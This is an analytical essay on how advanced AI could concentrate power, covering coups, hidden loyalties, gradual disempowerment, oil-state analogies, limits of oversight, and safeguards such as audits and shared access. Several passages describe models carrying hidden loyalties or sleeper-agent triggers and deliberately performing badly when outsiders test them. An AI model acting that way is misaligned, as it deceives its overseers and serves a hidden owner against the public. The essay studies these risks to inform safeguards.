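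The second risk factor is hidden loyalty, where a system appears to serve its users while advancing somebody else's interests. Forethought considers senior people at a leading AI company the most likely source, because they control how the company trains its models. If each generation of models helps to build the next, a hidden loyalty could be passed down until it reached systems that a government had bought. Even if an army vetted its purchases carefully, it might do so too late, and it might lack AI good enough to do the vetting.

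The third is exclusive access. A few people might have much better AI than everyone else because only a few companies could afford to build it, because one company's AI had sped up its own research, or because a government had merged the companies. Employees within a company could also lose access as models became more dangerous and AI took over their research, while the chief executive could insist on keeping it.

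Withholding a dangerous model from the public is often responsible, but it also gives the developer exclusive access. When Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release, it protected people from attackers but left itself and 52 chosen organisations with an ability that nobody else could buy. Forethought proposes that developers in this position share dangerous capabilities with several trusted bodies that can monitor one another.

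The three risk factors reinforce one another. An executive whose AI researchers do whatever they are told could have them build a hidden loyalty into the next model. Exclusive access would make that loyalty harder for outsiders to find. The model could also perform badly on purpose when outsiders tested it, so that they underestimated its owner's capabilities.

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies have had almost none, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be. Replacing those soldiers with AI would remove the protection that has worked best in the countries that seem safest. A coup might not require replacing all of them, since some have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

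Armies usually buy new technology slowly. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours in an interview that this makes her more worried, because an army with little practice at vetting AI might suddenly adopt it in a crisis. She cites the Manhattan Project as proof that governments can move quickly. Her concern is reasonable, but an argument that treats both slow and fast adoption as alarming needs more evidence of how armies behave under pressure than one wartime project.

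### Losing control without a coup

Hadshar thinks that research on coups can draw attention away from less dramatic routes to concentrated power. In one of her scenarios, Americans still vote and are richer than before, but political parties choose candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the companies behind them. Most people have no job, so candidates compete to offer the best handouts. A few people decide foreign policy, investment and much of what the public reads.

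Her explanation is that existing checks developed over centuries to work "at human speeds and human capability levels". Forethought expects advanced systems to do a month's thinking, or perhaps a year's, in a day. Judge Lin took 17 days to suspend the directives against Anthropic, which is quick for a court. In that time, a government with such systems could have done 17 months' thinking about its next move, or perhaps 17 years'. It would still have needed time to act, and a judge with similar systems could also have worked faster.

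Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence over institutions without anyone seeking power. They distinguish the influence people exert deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, from the influence they have because institutions need their labour. About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour for more than a century, so governments and companies that want to prosper have had to keep workers reasonably healthy, educated and willing. If AI does most of the work, that second kind of influence shrinks, and the first weakens too, since strikes have little effect when nobody needs the strikers' labour.

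A state depends on its citizens in three main ways, according to Kulveit and his colleagues:

1. They pay taxes. A government that lives on the profits of AI companies would have less to lose by neglecting everybody else.
2. They staff the police, the intelligence services and the army. These people can refuse orders, and a government cannot treat their families and neighbours too badly. Automated surveillance could also stop a protest before it grew.
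3. They write and apply the law. If AI did most of the drafting and interpreting, the law could become too complicated for citizens to use without AI.

Competition pushes governments to replace people in these jobs, because a country that keeps them may fall behind one that doesn't. The results might look excellent for some time, with less crime, less petty corruption and quicker public services. A forum would therefore find the process hard to catch, because each step could be lawful, sensible and popular, with no misconduct to judge.

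Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out politics. They include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, so society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and a society could likewise have a major conflict over AI before the AI that people fear exists.

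Events in 2026 partly support Jedlička. Majorities of Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast, senators proposed bans and public ownership, and nonprofits sued to stop frontier development. All this happened while most people still had their jobs. But the opposition has not yet slowed AI much, and Kulveit and his colleagues would reply that AI companies can spend their growing wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion. The outcome may depend on timing. Hadshar points out that manual work could be harder to automate than office work. If so, some workers would gain bargaining power before losing it, and they could use those years to strengthen the institutions they would later depend on.

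Hadshar's interviewer raised a simpler objection. Pensioners and unemployed people produce little for the economy, yet they vote, and democratic governments look after them. Hadshar agrees that people value political equality for its own sake, but she does not want to rely on this, because most of the world does not live in democracies and opinions could change quickly once AI produces much of what people read. Pensioners are also a minority whom working people expect to join, and no country has tried to keep a democracy going when almost nobody's work was needed.

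### What oil money does to governments

Researchers on both kinds of scenario look for evidence in countries that depend on oil revenue. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the idea to a 1970 essay about Iran, in which Hossein Mahdavy observed that a government with a large income from oil can fund itself without taxing its citizens. This leaves it freer to buy off some critics and coerce the rest. Later writers reversed the slogan of the American Revolution to "no representation without taxation".

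*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviews the hundreds of studies that followed. The firmest finding is that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. Between 1960 and 2008, no authoritarian country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully transitioned to democracy. A pooled analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil harmed democracy to a more than trivial degree. Other minerals and farm products do not consistently have this effect, and oil's effect seems to have emerged only after the 1970s.

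Critics suspect that bad government leads to more oil production, rather than the reverse. Ross replies that bad government reduces exploration and production, because oil companies avoid countries where they might lose their investment. Rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometre as developing countries. If oil had no political effect, the most troubled countries should therefore have had less recorded oil.

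The evidence on existing democracies is mixed. Some studies that Ross reviews find that oil makes them more stable, others find no such benefit, and a few find that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and harms the rest. Smith and Waldner argue that the curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that it disappears once they correct for the way a few small states there distort the sample. Latin America's oil producers became democratic after the early 1980s, and oil may have helped some new democracies last. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, find that Guyana's politics have not changed in the way the theory predicts. They blame the country's political troubles on winner-take-all elections between ethnic groups.

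Norway is the usual example of a democracy that oil wealth did not undermine. One explanation is that its institutions were already strong before it had oil money, which would be good news for other old democracies. Hadshar suggests another explanation, that Norway never depended on oil as heavily as some other producers. By her rough estimates, oil supplies about 30 per cent of its government's revenue, compared with 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. If the share of revenue is what matters, we can learn little from Norway about a country that gets nearly all its revenue from AI.

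The research gives more reason to worry about China than about the United States, because the best-supported finding concerns governments that are already authoritarian. José Kaire, a political scientist who studies repression, suggests another reason for concern about China in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire, 2026). Xi Jinping's close control of the AI sector may be creating a new elite that owes its success to him, which would make him less dependent on the old one. Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this goes.

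Oil is an imperfect guide to AI in two respects. An oil-rich ruler still needs soldiers. The Shah of Iran had plenty of oil money, but his last government fell in February 1979 when the army declared itself neutral. AI might supply both the money and the soldiers, which would make it more dangerous than oil. On the other hand, the owners of an AI company can bargain with the government, which an oil field cannot do. A state that lived on taxes from two or three such companies might neglect its citizens but still have to please the companies.

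### Overseers who cannot follow the explanation

A forum can have every power on Bovens's list and still fail because it doesn't understand what it is judging. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always tacitly assumed that rulers and ruled think in roughly similar ways. Citizens can follow a minister's reasons, notice when an official abuses a power, and judge whether an expert's advice worked.

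Rost separates two obstacles to understanding an AI system, opacity and incomprehensibility. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will offend again, even though its owner kept its workings secret. The judges had to read a warning about its limits. COMPAS was opaque, but a person who saw its workings could have understood them. A more capable system might be incomprehensible, so that a person could see everything inside it and still be unable to follow its reasoning. Better tools for studying AI can remove opacity but may not make such a system understandable.

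With ordinary institutions, one strong check can make up for a weak one. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still see whether inflation is on target, summon the governor to testify, and eventually appoint a successor. Rost expects these checks to fail together when the overseer is far less capable than the party it oversees, because each check requires the overseer to evaluate what that party has done.

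Rost considers an AI system that itself holds limited public authority and at least tries to do its job. The system falls short on all six of Rost's conditions, and four of these failures are structural, meaning that they would persist however people built the system. A company or government that merely owns such a system is a different case, because people remain in charge. The last column below extends the list to these owners.

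| Condition | Rost's finding for a superintelligent authority | For people who hold such a system |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Structural failure; needs new theory | They can give reasons, but perhaps not the reasons behind the system's advice |
| Accountability | Fails for now; technical progress might help | A forum can question and dismiss them, but may be unable to check their answers |
| Corrigibility: others can correct it or shut it down | Fails for now; technical progress might help | They may be able to stop the system, while outsiders have to ask them to |
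| Non-domination | Structural failure; needs new theory | Elections and courts still restrain them while enough people enforce the results |
| Subsidiarity: decisions stay at the lowest level that can handle them | Structural failure; better design might fix it | They acquire more and more tasks because they do them better |
| Resilience | Structural failure; better design might fix it | Everybody who relies on their system fails when it does |

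The gap was much smaller in the Medicare breach. The Australian parliamentary committee struggled because nearly all the evidence was on OpenAI's computers, and a law could have given the committee access. If the agent had been far more capable, the committee might have had all the logs and still needed OpenAI to explain them.

### Rival systems and missing evidence

No publicly known coup has used AI in the way Forethought describes. Its examples are hypothetical, as are most of those in the work on gradual disempowerment. Researchers also cannot say with much confidence whether AI is concentrating power now. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues found no overall measure of how AI shifts power between companies, governments and everyone else. They proposed one, but had decided only what it should cover.

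Some of the conditions for this exist. Researchers have deliberately trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until they meet a particular cue. Companies use models internally for months before selling them, and Amodei says that in 2026 AI began doing more of the work of building its successors. Hadshar cites Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, as a model whose owner openly tried to make it follow a political agenda. Users noticed, but they might have missed a subtler attempt.

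Other evidence is against the prediction, at least for now. Forethought expected the number of frontier developers to shrink and the leader's advantage to grow. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level, Google was close, and the best Chinese models were some months behind, so no developer had an overwhelming advantage to exploit. But Forethought expects the decisive lead to appear after AI can do nearly all AI research by itself, so a close race before then doesn't rule it out. Hadshar concedes that if AI never improved beyond its level when she spoke, she would expect only a moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

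Overseers can use AI too. A parliamentary committee will never have enough staff to read 50 petabytes of data, but a capable model could search it for signs of misconduct. It could also check a ministry's contracts or a company's safety reports for a small fraction of what people would cost. The overseer needs access to the records and a model that is not much worse than the one it is checking. That model also needs to come from a different supplier, since a system with a hidden loyalty to its owner could not be relied on to report the owner's misconduct.

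Unreliable AI may also restrain ambitious leaders. 80,000 Hours suggests that someone who doubts that an AI system will follow instructions will hesitate to use it to seize power. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did poorly in alignment tests, and a cautious person planning to seize power would have done the same. This restraint would weaken as alignment research succeeded, so work that makes AI safer in other respects could also make it more useful to a would-be dictator.

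### Safeguards and the links they protect

Most of the proposed safeguards try to restore something that human staff used to provide.

| Safeguard | Link it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared access to the strongest models | Rivals, auditors and legislators can keep up with the holder | It can spread dangerous abilities |
| Several suppliers of government and military AI | One developer's hidden loyalty does not control enough force | The suppliers may all have used the same model in their work |
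| Audits for hidden loyalties | Buyers know whose interests a system serves | Auditors need deep access and good AI of their own |
| Rules on government use | Officials cannot use the state's AI for a party or a person | A leader may control the people who enforce the rules |
| Models that refuse unlawful orders | Refusal survives when AI replaces soldiers and officials | Somebody has to decide what is unlawful |

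Forethought proposes sharing different AI capabilities with different people. Help with planning and strategy would be widely available, because most uses are harmless and a monopoly would be dangerous. Cyber capabilities would go first to those who protect critical systems, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Several branches of government would oversee weapons research, and a company's employees and auditors would keep access to the AI that builds new AI.

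Using several suppliers reduces the risk of a coup only if no single supplier's systems are enough to take power. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 5 per cent chance of having built a hidden loyalty into its systems. If a coup needs the systems of two suppliers, the risk is at most 0.7 per cent, since both would have to be loyal to the same person. But if one supplier's systems are enough, using three suppliers instead of one raises the risk from 5 to 14 per cent. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so an army would have to split its AI systems into small shares among many suppliers or keep most of its force human.

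Audits have some experimental support. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. Forethought accordingly wants auditors to be able to inspect a model's internals, its training data and the code behind it. However, researchers had planted the flaw in this experiment as an exercise, and a chief executive with better AI than the auditors would hide a flaw more carefully. Forethought therefore also wants security measures that constrain the most senior people, for example by splitting training work between teams and having several people review all the code.

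The proposed rules on government use would forbid officials to use the state's AI to benefit a political party, and would stop any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. Junior officers might each command a small group of systems, so that a general would still have to persuade them. Large operations could require several approvals and be subject to a court's veto. Forethought also suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that suppressing an uprising would depend on human soldiers.

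A model that refused unlawful orders would be the closest replacement for the reluctant soldiers in Seoul. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Unlawful orders are harder to identify in a constitutional crisis than in cases of ordinary crime, because a president and a parliament may each insist that the other is breaking the law. A model that picked a side would be exercising power that nobody had given it. It could refuse to use force for either side, but that may favour whoever already controls the government buildings.

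American law may also discourage this safeguard. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, a secretary who considers an order lawful could label a supplier a supply-chain risk if its model refuses the order as unlawful. Congress could prevent this by requiring such refusals in military systems, as it already requires soldiers to obey only lawful orders.

A leader determined to seize power might remove any of these safeguards. Forethought thinks they would still help, because removing some of them requires another party's agreement, and because many people who would take power if it came to them easily would not work for years to get it.

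### When the fear itself concentrates power

People who fear a rival's power grab have a reason to gather power first. This is the displacement argument applied to a would-be dictator instead of a careless developer. It can justify an American lead over China, a government takeover of the companies, or a company's refusal to give the government what it wants. 80,000 Hours warns that publicising the danger could set off a scramble, in which each side seizes what power it can because it expects the others to do the same.

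A single AI project would have no competitor to race against and could spend more on security, and fewer people would have access to dangerous abilities. But it would also be the only body able to audit its own systems, and the army and the civil service would both depend on it. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid centralising AI unless other risks make it necessary and, if they do centralise it, to put the project under legislators, courts and preferably allied countries. Even ordinary oversight shifts power, since a rule that lets officials inspect and block a company's models makes it harder for the company's executives to seize power but easier for the officials to do so.

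We can test people who claim to need power to stop a tyrant by whether they will accept limits that would also stop them from becoming tyrants. Forethought argues that nearly everyone has reason to agree to such limits while nobody knows who will come out ahead. A company or government with a commanding lead would give up far more by agreeing. Developers that are roughly level, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in November 2026, should therefore find it easier to agree than they would after one of them had won.
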